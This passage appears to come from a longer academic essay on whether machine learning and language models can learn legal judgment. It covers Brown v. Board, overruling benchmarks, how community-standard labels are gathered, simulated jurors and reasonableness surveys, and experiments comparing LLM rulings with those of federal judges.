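One group contained Carter's claims that segregation harms Black children and is unconstitutional, and three of Wilson's claims, including his concession that "separate but equal" might not be valid. The other contained the claim that Plessy and Gong Lum required the Court to uphold the Kansas law. Huntsman concludes that the method mirrors the Court's reasoning.

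That goes too far, because the formula gives the same score whichever group we accept. Huntsman chooses between the groups using outside facts, here the "doll test", in which psychologists found that many Black children preferred white dolls to Black ones. This evidence supports the claim that segregation does harm. But Wilson's third claim in the same group was that segregation is detrimental to Black children "but legally insignificant". The Court accepted the first half of that claim and rejected the second. The consistency ratings did not separate the factual question from the legal one. The models were also trained long after 1954, so the experiment can't show what earlier texts would have supported.

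### Whether the premise is already in the text

A defender of machine learning can reply that the missing moral premise was available in writing. By 1953, a large collection of American texts would have included the Declaration of Independence, the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection, Harlan's dissent, abolitionist books and the briefs in the graduate-school cases. A language model trained on that collection could have generated a case against segregation, probably quite a good one.

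The same collection would have contained many defences of segregation. Caputo calls such models majoritarian because the view that dominates the training data tends to dominate the output. This is too simple, since a model can also reproduce a minority view when prompted to. But the ability to write both opinions doesn't determine which one the model should adopt as its ruling. Caputo compares Dworkin's fit to the first stage of training and justification to the second, in which developers steer the model towards certain principles. If he is right, the deciding premise comes largely from the developers, and segregationist developers in 1953 could have trained the same model to side with Kansas.

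Defenders can also point out that judges learn from the record too. The justices of 1954 had no special source of moral data, yet they reached a different answer from predecessors who had read the same cases and grown up in the same country. So a system that learns from the past does not necessarily repeat it. But most judges with the same materials had upheld segregation, so it is fair to ask defenders for more than this possibility. Someone would have to test a model to show that it could have joined the minority.

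### Regularities and norms

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects to treating the two kinds of learning as equivalent. Her paper *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (2021) compares legal norms with the rules that "artificial legal intelligence" infers from data. A legal norm attaches a legal effect to certain conditions, so people can rely on it and argue about what it means. An inferred rule describes a pattern, and its content depends on what the designers chose to measure and optimise.

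A decade after Brown, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Someone who recorded only what school boards did, like Hart's observer at the traffic lights, would have correctly inferred that Southern schools separated children by race, but the schools were still breaking the law. Segregation on that scale would refute a statistical rule that schools are integrated, but here it violated a legal norm without refuting it.

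Hildebrandt also argues that judging depends on tacit knowledge of a shared world, which judges have because they live in it as human beings. On her view, computers lack this knowledge, and "an algorithm cannot be trained on future data". Judges can't be trained on future data either, so this distinguishes them from programs only if judges can imagine a different future and programs can't. That was more plausible for the outcome predictors of 2021 than it is for current language models, which can at least describe arrangements that have never existed. Her point about tacit knowledge is stronger, but seven justices who lived in the shared world, and had never had to ride in the carriage for Black passengers, still treated the insult in segregation as something Black people had read into it.

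### What summaries leave out

Diver and McBride (2022), in *Argument by Numbers*, are more worried about lawyers relying on statistical tools for research and drafting than about a machine replacing the judge. They compare the original legal texts to a "lossless" recording and the tools' output to a "lossy" one, like a compressed music file that sounds fine although some data is missing. A search program ranks cases by a statistical measure of relevance, which may differ from their relevance to a legal argument. Lawyers then cite the cases near the top, courts repeat the citations, and the next version of the program learns from the result.

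If a lawyer for the families had asked such a tool about school segregation in 1951, it would have listed Plessy, Gong Lum and dozens of state rulings that followed them. Harlan's dissent would have come near the bottom because courts had seldom relied on it. McLaurin might have been missing, since it concerned a university that had already admitted the student. The lawyer could still have found both, but would have had less reason to look. Diver and McBride think lawyers' vigilance is not enough protection against this, and they want the companies that sell the tools to show that their systems meet the legal system's standards.

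They describe a risk but do not measure it. Their main evidence on search is a study that found that different legal databases return very different results for the same query. Lawyers used summaries that lost detail long before computers, including digests, textbooks and the short notes publishers print above a judgment. A newer system that retrieves the whole opinion and quotes from it may lose less than a printed digest did. The feedback loop is the more serious problem, because it could narrow the range of arguments courts hear even if every text remains available.

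Diver and McBride also follow the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in valuing argument for its own sake. Courts show people respect by listening to their view of the law, even when ruling against them. The plaintiffs in the Kansas court lost, but their case put on the record the court's finding that segregation harmed Black children, which the Supreme Court later quoted. A reliable forecast of defeat might have persuaded them not to sue.

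### Statistical precedent

Vanderstichele examined nine experiments with case law and asked whether a program's prediction of how courts would decide a case could count as "statistical precedent". She puts such predictions in a category of their own, separate from law, the facts of a case, and secondary sources such as textbooks. She argues that courts can and even should engage with them.

A judge can engage with a precedent more easily than with a prediction. In Brown, the Court distinguished Gong Lum by showing that the parties in that case never challenged segregation itself. A figure such as "courts upheld segregation in 97 per cent of similar cases" gives a judge no rationale to distinguish. She can ask which cases the program counted as similar, but the answer may be a long list of word frequencies. In that figure, a hundred courts that followed Plessy also count as a hundred pieces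 of evidence, although most of them were bound to follow it.

Chinese courts have put a version of this idea into practice. In a December 2022 opinion on artificial intelligence in the courts, the Supreme People's Court supported alerts for judgments that deviate from those in similar cases. The court also said that the technology must only assist judges, who remain responsible for their decisions. Suppose that sentences in similar theft cases average 12 months and usually fall within 3 months of that. A simple version of such a system would issue an alert for a draft sentence of 30 months.

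Such alerts serve a legal value, treating like cases alike, and an unexplained sentence of 30 months may come from carelessness or a bribe. An alert does not bind a judge as a precedent does, but if she has to explain every departure from the average to a supervisor, the average gains some practical authority. In 1951, Judge Waties Waring of South Carolina dissented in one of the cases that became part of Brown and wrote that segregation is in itself inequality. A deviation alert would have passed his two colleagues' opinions and correctly flagged his as out of line with similar cases, but a supervisor would have been wrong to treat that departure as an error.

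### Recognising that a precedent has lost its force

A program can't tell from the text of Plessy alone that courts no longer follow it, because the text hasn't changed since 1896. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) defines a case as overruled when a court with the necessary power decides a later, relevant case differently. A program therefore needs the later cases and the hierarchy of the courts. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025), the high court overrules past cases by deleting from the data those whose labels disagree with its current reasoning. Both models start with a court that has already changed its mind, so they can represent the change in 1954 but not the reasons for it.

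Language models could learn from a later opinion that a precedent was overruled. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes an older test in which a model must decide whether a single sentence overrules earlier law. The sentences that don't were chosen at random, so a model may pass by recognising words typical of overruling. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley set a more realistic task in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025). They collected 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, and gave five models the full text of the later decision. The models had to name the overruled case, confirm that the later case had overruled the earlier one, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier had overruled the later. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

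| Model | Name the case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.19 | 75.42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31 | 42.37 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47 | 6.36 | 62.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85 | 11.86 | 91.95 |
| Qwen3 | 2.12 | 1.27 | 97.46 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logic, such as the order of the dates, and do not really understand the opinions. The design makes this hard to establish, because the right answer was always "true" in the second task and always "false" in the third. A program that answered "false" every time would also get 100 per cent in the last column. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case far more often than it confirmed the same fact, but it answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 questions in the second task, so some of its low score must reflect caution. The scores of 1 or 2 per cent are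 so low that a technical problem with the long texts also seems possible.

GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82 per cent of the pairs decided since 1954, 54 per cent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 per cent of the 17 earlier ones. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on older cases to old-fashioned legal language and to training data that consist mostly of modern texts. Recent overrulings are also more widely discussed, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-5's training data. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

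There is no separate result for Brown, which would be a difficult case for a test based on explicit wording because the Court did not expressly say it was overruling Plessy. The Court wrote that any language in Plessy contrary to its finding "is rejected", and it limited its conclusion to public education.

Even a model that learns that Brown replaced Plessy may not learn what principle Brown stands for. Biblarz (2023), in *Intangible Factors*, studied 82 Supreme Court rulings on school segregation and found that the meaning of "segregation" kept changing. At different times it referred to a law that separates children, an unequal mix of pupils, or laws meant to preserve such a mix. *Taking the Name Brown in Vain* (2025) accuses the Court of misusing Brown in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The outcome of Brown fits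 equally well with a ban on all classification by race, which would support the 2023 decision, and with a ban on laws that keep one group in a lower position, which might not.

### Models that stop before Brown

Asking a current language model to decide *Brown* would prove nothing, because its training data include the ruling and seventy years of praise for it. A proper test needs a model whose training data end in 1953. Researchers have begun to build models with fixed cut-off dates, often for financial forecasting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of older Polish, lists several, mostly with cut-offs between 1999 and 2024, though a few stop much earlier.

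*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913, including law books and court proceedings. Ranke-4B, from another team, is a family of models with training cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. The training texts for the later ones could have covered Plessy and Gaines, but not Sweatt or McLaurin. Another family has cut-offs as late as 1963, but its models are small, trained on newspapers, and designed to classify text and fill gaps in it rather than write opinions. None of these projects reports a test on segregation. There appears to be no published experiment in which a model trained only on texts from before 1954 had to decide Brown.

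Such an experiment would face two practical problems. Later information can leak into the training data, because old books often carry modern notes and catalogue entries. Luo and colleagues mention a model with a 1930 cut-off that could name the American president of 1936. The second stage of training can also bring in the raters' modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by building the answers almost entirely from words in the historical source texts, though they used a modern language model to write many of the questions.

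The other problem is that their model is weak. It scored 27.9 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 per cent right. A modern model with four billion parameters scored 51.6 per cent. If their model upheld segregation, we couldn't tell whether the law of its time or its own poor reasoning was the reason.

Luo and colleagues do provide a measure that would suit a first attempt. They calculate how much a text surprises a model, in bits per byte:

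surprise = −ln *p*(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

A researcher could give a 1953 model the facts of Brown and an opinion for each side, similar in length and style, and see which opinion it gives a higher probability. This would test prediction, so a higher probability for the segregationist opinion would show only that the model predicted that the Court would follow Plessy. To test whether the model could justify a change, the researcher would have to ask for its own ruling and reasons, then vary the facts. For example, she could make the schools' buildings, teachers and budgets identical and see whether it still ruled against segregation.

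## Learning community standards from dress codes to the reasonable person

Judges supplied most of the real data in the cases so far. But some legal standards refer to what a community accepts, and for those the obvious data are ordinary people's judgments. These are easier to collect than court decisions, because a researcher can put the same facts to hundreds of people and vary them at will. However, people answer differently when they think they are describing something than when they think they are judging it.

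### Describing a dog and judging it

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes for *Judging facts, judging norms*. Each code forbids three features, and having any one of them is a violation.

| Code | Forbidden features | Extra violations from factual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | high skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | under 8 points |
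| School meals | high sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments. To produce the factual labels, 20 people who had not seen the code recorded which of the three features each item had, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. To produce the normative labels, another 20 people read the code, decided whether each item broke it, and then named the features that justified their answer. The two sets of labels would agree if applying a rule only meant finding the facts and drawing the conclusion. The last column of the table shows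 how much larger, on average, the share of violations was in the factual labels than in the normative labels.

People can see every forbidden feature in an item and still judge that it doesn't break the code. In an invented example, 20 people describe a photograph of a big sheepdog, muddy from a walk, with its teeth showing. The features "large", "not well groomed" and "appears aggressive" each get 11 ticks, a majority. Thirteen people tick at least one feature, which makes the factual label 65 per cent. But only nine of the 20 people who read the pet code, or 45 per cent, say that the dog violates it. A program that followed the majority would ban the dog based on the factual labels but admit it based on the judgments of violation.

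Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm somebody. Suppose a labeller thinks the probability that the dog is aggressive is *p*, and that a wrongful ban costs *a* and a missed violation costs *m*. She does better to report a violation only if

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a labeller needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrongful ban is three times as bad, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. At 60 per cent, she would therefore tick "appears aggressive" on the factual form and "no violation" on the other. The researchers didn't measure how bad each mistake was, so this is a plausible explanation of the gap and not a finding.

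A more mundane explanation is that the factual form gives people three chances to say yes. If labellers ticked each feature by mistake 5 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent of them would report a violation by a harmless dog. This can't fully explain the gap, because 11 of the 12 features also got more ticks individually on the factual form. Missing context doesn't seem to explain it either. A third group recorded the features after learning what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office, and their labels still differed significantly from the verdicts under all four codes.

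The difference was largest in doubtful cases. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 38 per cent of the meals, and to 63 per cent of the meals on which the factual labellers disagreed among themselves. The overall figure for comments was only 3.5 per cent. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random set of photographs would probably show a smaller gap.

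They then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations under every code. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. Developers work hard for much smaller gains in accuracy. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice, but they found few disclosures, including one for a system that checks clothing on construction sites.

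"Large" has the same open texture as "vehicle", so somebody has to decide how to treat a dog on the borderline. Someone who believes in strict rules could say that the harsher model is correct because the code bans large dogs and the dog is large, but that assumes the decision has already been made. Courts also seldom require the facts to come first, and American juries usually return a verdict without reporting what they found. If people lean towards leniency in close cases, they are applying a value that appears in neither the code nor the list of features. A model can learn that value from their verdicts, but not from factual labels, however many it has.

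### Between the average and the ideal

The pet code lists what to look for, but no such list exists for negligence cases, where the jury has to decide whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Lawyers disagree about whether this person is typical or admirable, and *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) describes the two camps. On the statistical view, which many scholars attribute to Holmes, reasonable care is average care. On the prescriptive view, it is the care people ought to take, since average people sometimes behave badly. Justice Stephen Breyer once mocked the statistical view by working out that the average American was a married, working white woman of 35 with a high school degree.

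Tobia studied how people use the word "reasonable" by asking about quantities that the law leaves to reasonableness, such as the delay before a criminal trial. On average, people thought the typical delay was 17 weeks, the ideal delay 7 and the reasonable delay 10. For the time allowed to return a product, they gave 4 weeks as typical, 6 as ideal and 5 as reasonable. In many areas of law, the reasonable amount fell between the typical and ideal amounts, and the two together predicted it better than either did alone. Tobia concludes that the concept is partly statistical and partly prescriptive.

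His averages also show why this is hard to learn from records of what people do. If we write

reasonable = *w* × average + (1 − *w*) × ideal,

then *w* is 0.3 for the trial and 0.5 for the returned product. A program with perfect statistics on trial delays would have only the first ingredient. It would still need people's ideals, and it would need to know how far people let common practice pull them away from those ideals, which differs from one question to the next.

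### Simulated jurors

Language models might have learned all of this from what people write. Arbel (2025) tested this in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating three published experiments with models in place of people, producing more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Every answer came from a fresh session, so a model could not compare two versions of a story and adjust its answers to fit. In most sessions the model played a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leaned Democrat. Arbel matched the personas to the American population.

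The first experiment, from Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), used four accident stories in which the defendant had failed to take a precaution, and varied the precaution's cost and how many other people took it. People's ratings of negligence rose by an average of 5 points on a 21-point scale when the precaution was common, but its cost made no significant difference. This is the reverse of what one would predict from law and economics textbooks, so a model that had only memorised doctrine should have got these results wrong.

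Arbel's twelve models mostly moved in the same direction as people, but much less. The closest model with a persona moved by 2.6 points. The average across models was apparently 0.91 points with personas and 0.6 without, less than a fifth of the human effect. Like people, the models showed no significant response to cost, but the same would be true of a model that hardly reacted to anything.

In the second experiment, a shop assures a customer that there is no extra fee, but the fine print adds one of $2.99. Ordinary people were more inclined than students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools to think a court would enforce the fee. Most models' average ratings of enforceability fell within one standard deviation of the ordinary people's average. This is a lenient test, because that range usually contains about two thirds of individual answers. On whether the customer had consented,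 about four of the twelve models fell within the ordinary people's range and five within the lawyers'.

The third experiment is the most interesting because its result is odd. A man buys something to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to him, yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that version. Arbel writes that models reproduced this paradox. However, he tested nine models, left six that contradicted it out of his main comparison, and names GPT-4 Turbo as an exception among the remaining three, which leaves two. He acknowledges the selection and calls the result exploratory, but two models out of nine are weak support for the claim that language models share people's idea of consent.

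All three experiments were published before Arbel ran his, so some models' training data may have included the findings. His more cautious conclusion, that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, fits the negligence results well. This is a serious limitation for a legal standard, since a negligence case often depends on how much weight each consideration gets.

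### Twenty-six models and 25 questions

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, took Tobia's 13 questions, added 12 of their own and put them to 500 Americans and 26 models. Half of the people gave the ideal amount. The researchers compared the models with the other half, about 250 people, who gave the reasonable amount. Each model answered every question 20 times and was told not to reason first. The table gives median answers for some of the questions on which people and models differed. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's, with ties counted as half.

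| Reasonable amount | People | Models | Probability that the model's is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 0.79 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Ban on working for a competitor (months) | 6 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 0.17 |
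| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 0.29 |

The distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and on 19 one group tended to give higher answers than the other. These counts make the models look worse than they are, because the tests treated 20 answers from one model like answers from 20 different people. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Most were moderate, and only four questions had a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2. Models and people gave practically indistinguishable answers about the reasonable delay to a building project and the number of inappropriate comments a colleague may make before being reported. Patel and colleagues are right that the models broadly track human judgment, but their claim that no median was "wildly divergent" is hard to reconcile with medians of 90 and ten days of detention.

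They also see signs that models favour governments and corporations, and the table contains their main examples. Other answers suggest the opposite. The models set lower limits than people did on the fee a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate, the number of data breaches at technology companies, and the size of builders' cost overruns. The estimate about pollution is also a forecast, so it may reflect an expectation that the company will behave well rather than leniency towards it. The researchers did not design the questions to detect such a bias, and they call for further tests.

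Some of the apparent bias may be legal knowledge. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which was also the models' median answer. Almost all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable. The answers to these two questions are probably in the training data, although Patel and colleagues think that is unlikely for their questions in general. People who have never read the statutes have to rely on their own sense of what is fair. If this explanation is right, the models failed to match the public on these questions because they gave the answer in the law. The researchers could test this by asking about invented countries with no such statutes.

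The landlord question also shows how uniform the models' answers were. On 20 of the 25 questions, the spread of their answers differed significantly from that of people's answers, and it was usually much narrower. At least half of their answers on the permit were exactly $50, while their answers on safety spending clustered more loosely around 5 per cent. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. The instruction to answer with only a number, without any facts or reasoning, probably encouraged this uniformity. But where people disagree about what is reasonable, a model that gives everyone the same figure conceals the disagreement.

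### Whose sense of the reasonable

To find out whose answers the models resembled, Patel and colleagues scored how similar each group's profile of 25 answers was to the models' profile, where 1 means the same pattern.

| Closer group | Similarity | Other group | Similarity | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 | 0.22 |
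| 45 and over | 0.706 | 18 to 44 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 | 0.25 |

These effects are small. An effect size of 0.25 means that a randomly drawn profile of graduates is closer to the models than one of non-graduates about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. For men and women the figure is 53 per cent. All four effects are statistically significant, but the researchers drew the profiles by computer simulation, and with enough draws almost any difference becomes significant. The human groups differed on only three questions. Men gave higher figures than women for interest rates and permit prices, and graduates gave higher figures than non-graduates for lawyers' fees. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may lean differently.

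A small average bias can still matter when groups disagree and one of them bears the consequences. Suppose 80 per cent of a city's residents think 20 minutes is a reasonable length for a traffic stop, while the other 20 per cent, whom the police stop far more often, think ten. The mean is 18 minutes, but the median is 20, so a model that reproduced the median perfectly would reflect only the majority's opinion. Weighting people by how often the police stop them would give a lower figure, but we can't decide from the survey whether to do that. Feminist scholars have long made a similar complaint about courts, whose "reasonable man" standard often reflected men's views.

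Arbel accepts that models have a "majoritarian bent", but he sees this as partly an advantage, because the usual alternative is a judge guessing about people unlike herself. His example is Leonard v. Pepsico, in which a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have thought a television advertisement was seriously offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, but the judge had no way to find out what they thought. A model playing teenage personas could give a rough idea. However, models tend to portray members of a group as stereotypes, and Arbel wants real people consulted wherever a decision strongly affects a minority.

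The human samples raise the same problem. Balagopalan and colleagues, who recruited online workers in the United States and Canada, expect verdicts to vary between cultures and over time. Tobia et al. (2025) propose that the ordinary notion of reasonableness has a common core across languages and cultures. Even if they are right, people in two countries could share the concept and still disagree about how much notice a landlord should give.

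### Matching a survey and applying the norm

A model that reproduced the answers of a perfectly representative survey, including their spread, would pass the first of the four tests if that test used opinions instead of court decisions. Whether the model had applied the law would depend on what reasonableness is. Miller and Perry (2012) argue in *The Reasonable Person* that only normative definitions are logically acceptable. On their view, the definition of reasonable care has to rest on an ethical commitment, such as maximising welfare or protecting equal freedom, and not on what people do or think.

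Judge Learned Hand's formula of 1947 requires a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Suppose a fence around the toy car track in the park costs $200 a season and prevents a 2 per cent chance of a $20,000 injury. Then *PL* is $400, so the owner should have put up the fence. But if no other owner in the country has one, people who judge as Jaeger's participants did would tend to excuse him, and so would a model that had learned from them. Hand rejected this excuse in 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

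Tobia's findings reduce the conflict, because people's judgments of what is reasonable reflect both what they think is common and their ideals. He also argues that the law should use this hybrid concept, partly because "reasonable person" originally had that meaning and partly because ordinary people still use it that way. The survey is only one premise of this argument about what the law ought to be. The argument is stronger for negligence, where jurors often decide, than for competition law, where courts do not ask the public which restraints of trade are unreasonable.

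Even for negligence, a survey is a poor imitation of a jury. Patel and colleagues' participants spent an average of six minutes and 41 seconds answering 25 questions and filling in a demographic form, or about 16 seconds a question. Jurors hear evidence about one defendant and argument from both sides, and receive instructions on the law. They then have to persuade each other, and may reach a conclusion that none of them held at first. To learn that kind of judgment, a model would need data on how people's views change when they hear the other side, and neither of the two studies of reasonableness collected any.

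Arbel's own proposal is modest enough to withstand most of these objections. He wants judges to consult simulated people as they consult a dictionary, and to remain free to depart from the result. The model and the prompt would be disclosed so that the parties could challenge them. A judge who consulted simulated people in the tugboat case would have learned that most people saw nothing wrong with a tug that had no radio, and would then have had to explain why the owners were liable anyway.

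## Federal judges and language models deciding the same cases

Surveys can't show when judges will depart from common opinion, as Hand did in the tugboat case, because respondents give a figure or a rating, not a ruling. In two earlier experiments, American federal judges ruled on versions of the same case. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave language models the same task and compared their rulings with the judges'.

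### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the judges' results for one of these experiments in 2016, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Thirty-one federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The defendant came across as sympathetic in only some versions, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent. A strict formalist would uphold the decision if it agreed with precedent and reverse it otherwise, regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

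In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, decide the appeal. Precedent strongly affected its rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students in the original experiment had decided in much the same way, whereas the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

The evidence on the judges is weaker than the evidence on the models because each half of the experiment had only about 15 judges. At that size, only a gap of roughly 35 percentage points would be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate influence of precedent on the judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, also describes sympathy as an influence only at the margins.

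GPT-4o did better than the judges on the second of the four tests, recovering the rule, because it treated the defendant's likeability as irrelevant, like the client's white hat. It failed the third test because its priorities did not match the judges'. This failure is a defect only if sympathy for the defendant deserved some weight.

Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", since judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad results. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes this passage. Posner and Saran also argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be the worse judge unless students make better judges than professionals do. But students may be worse judges for other reasons and still be right to ignore how likeable a defendant is, which has no obvious bearing on whether the lower court applied the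 law correctly. A fairer test of the judges' flexibility would vary a fact that is relevant to justice.

### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges. According to the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judges had to decide which state's law governed a car accident, and the researchers varied where the court sat, where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

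Suppose two people who live in Nebraska collide in Kansas. A court in Wyoming follows a rule and applies the law of the place of the accident, Kansas. A court in South Dakota follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both parties live, so they would count Nebraska law as the correct answer. The Czech magazine Computertrends lists how often each decision-maker gave the legally correct answer.

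| Decision-maker | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| o4-mini | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 |
| Federal judges | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 |

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska by coin toss would also give 50 per cent. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout are therefore not evidence of humane judgment, and the models may simply have misapplied the law.

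The judges face the same suspicion, but Posner and Saran defend them. Like Klerman and Spamann, they count any departure from the law as an error, but they add that departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness", in a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion. Under a standard, the judge must decide how much each connection matters. A South Dakota judge might choose Kansas law because Kansas has the strongest interest in how people drive on its roads. Her choice would count as an error in the experiment, although the standard leaves that evaluation to her.

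This defence covers only the judges under the standard. Those under Wyoming's rule had no such discretion, and they were more likely to follow the law, but not by a statistically significant margin. Overall, 32 of the 61 judges (52 per cent) were right. If half of them worked under each doctrine, a gap too small to be significant implies that at least a third of the judges under the rule applied the wrong state's law. The judges also did not favour the sympathetic party, so there is no sign that they were bending the law to help someone, and many of the 29 departures were probably mistakes.

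One commenter on Hacker News objected that federal judges leave technical questions to their clerks, and that most haven't done such an analysis in decades. If so, the experiment is a poor measure of what courts would decide. It is still good evidence that GPT-5 can apply both doctrines when told which court it sits in. But it provides little evidence of how the model weighs values, because the legal answer was supposed to be clear and the judges' answers showed no consistent alternative.

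### Law or justice, but no balance

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested that weighing more directly. They ran six experiments, totaling about 50,000 decisions, with short written cases in which a legal rule could conflict with justice in the particular circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

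Suppose a tenant may renew her lease if she gives notice by 1 June. She gives notice on 2 June because she was in hospital on 1 June. The landlord has lost nothing by the delay but wants her out. The rule allows the landlord to refuse the renewal, even though justice favours the tenant. Some people would enforce the deadline, others would excuse her, and many would change their minds if she had been a month late.

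The models did not balance law and justice as people did. They largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasoning, when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Having to give reasons or receiving precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the case, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

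A simple formula helps to explain what "ignoring justice" could mean here. Let the probability of a ruling for the tenant be

1 / (1 + e^−(*aL* + *bJ*)),

where *L* is 1 if the law favours her and −1 if it favours the landlord, *J* is the same for justice, and *a* and *b* are the weights of law and justice. Suppose that for people *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1. When the law favours the landlord, they rule for him 92 per cent of the time if justice is also on his side and 62 per cent if it is on hers. Now take a model with the same weight for justice but an *a* of 4. It rules for the landlord 99 and 95 per cent of the time. The two decision-makers care equally about justice in the sense of the formula, but its effect is 30 percentage points for people and only four for the model.

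So rigid decisions alone don't prove that a model gives justice no weight. A researcher would have to make the injustice increasingly severe and see whether the model's decision ever changes. For instance, the tenant might have been in a coma, or the landlord might have hidden her letter. The models' reasoning is further evidence, since it also left out justice. More tellingly, the models disregarded the law just as readily when asked for justice. The instruction apparently determines whether these models consider law or justice, while people consider both.

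### Where the balance might have gone

Posner's explanation is that the balance is missing from the text. In his lecture, he argued that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. Holmes similarly argued that an unspoken judgment lies behind a decision's logical form. If Posner is right, no instruction could bring out a balance the models never learned, and further training on published opinions would not help either.

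The result for predicting judges counts against a strict version of this explanation, because the models must have learned that judges are less formalist than the official story. They could have learned it from the dissents, newspapers, novels and century of scholarship on how judges really decide that are in their training data. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. The texts may reveal that judges sometimes bend a rule, and in which direction, without revealing how much injustice it takes for them to do so. A model trained on these texts should then shift in the right direction but not far enough, which is what Katz and Zamir found. Arbel's simulated jurors reacted to common precautions in the same muted way.

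Another possibility is that the models learned the balance but don't use it, because being asked to act as a judge leads them to write in the style of a judicial opinion. If so, the right prompt should get them to use it. The evidence is mixed. Asking for a prediction helped somewhat, but precedents hardly did, and Posner and Saran found no prompt that worked on the war-crimes appeal. The prediction result may only show that the models had read about research on how sympathy sways judges, a finding they could report without being able to strike the balance themselves.

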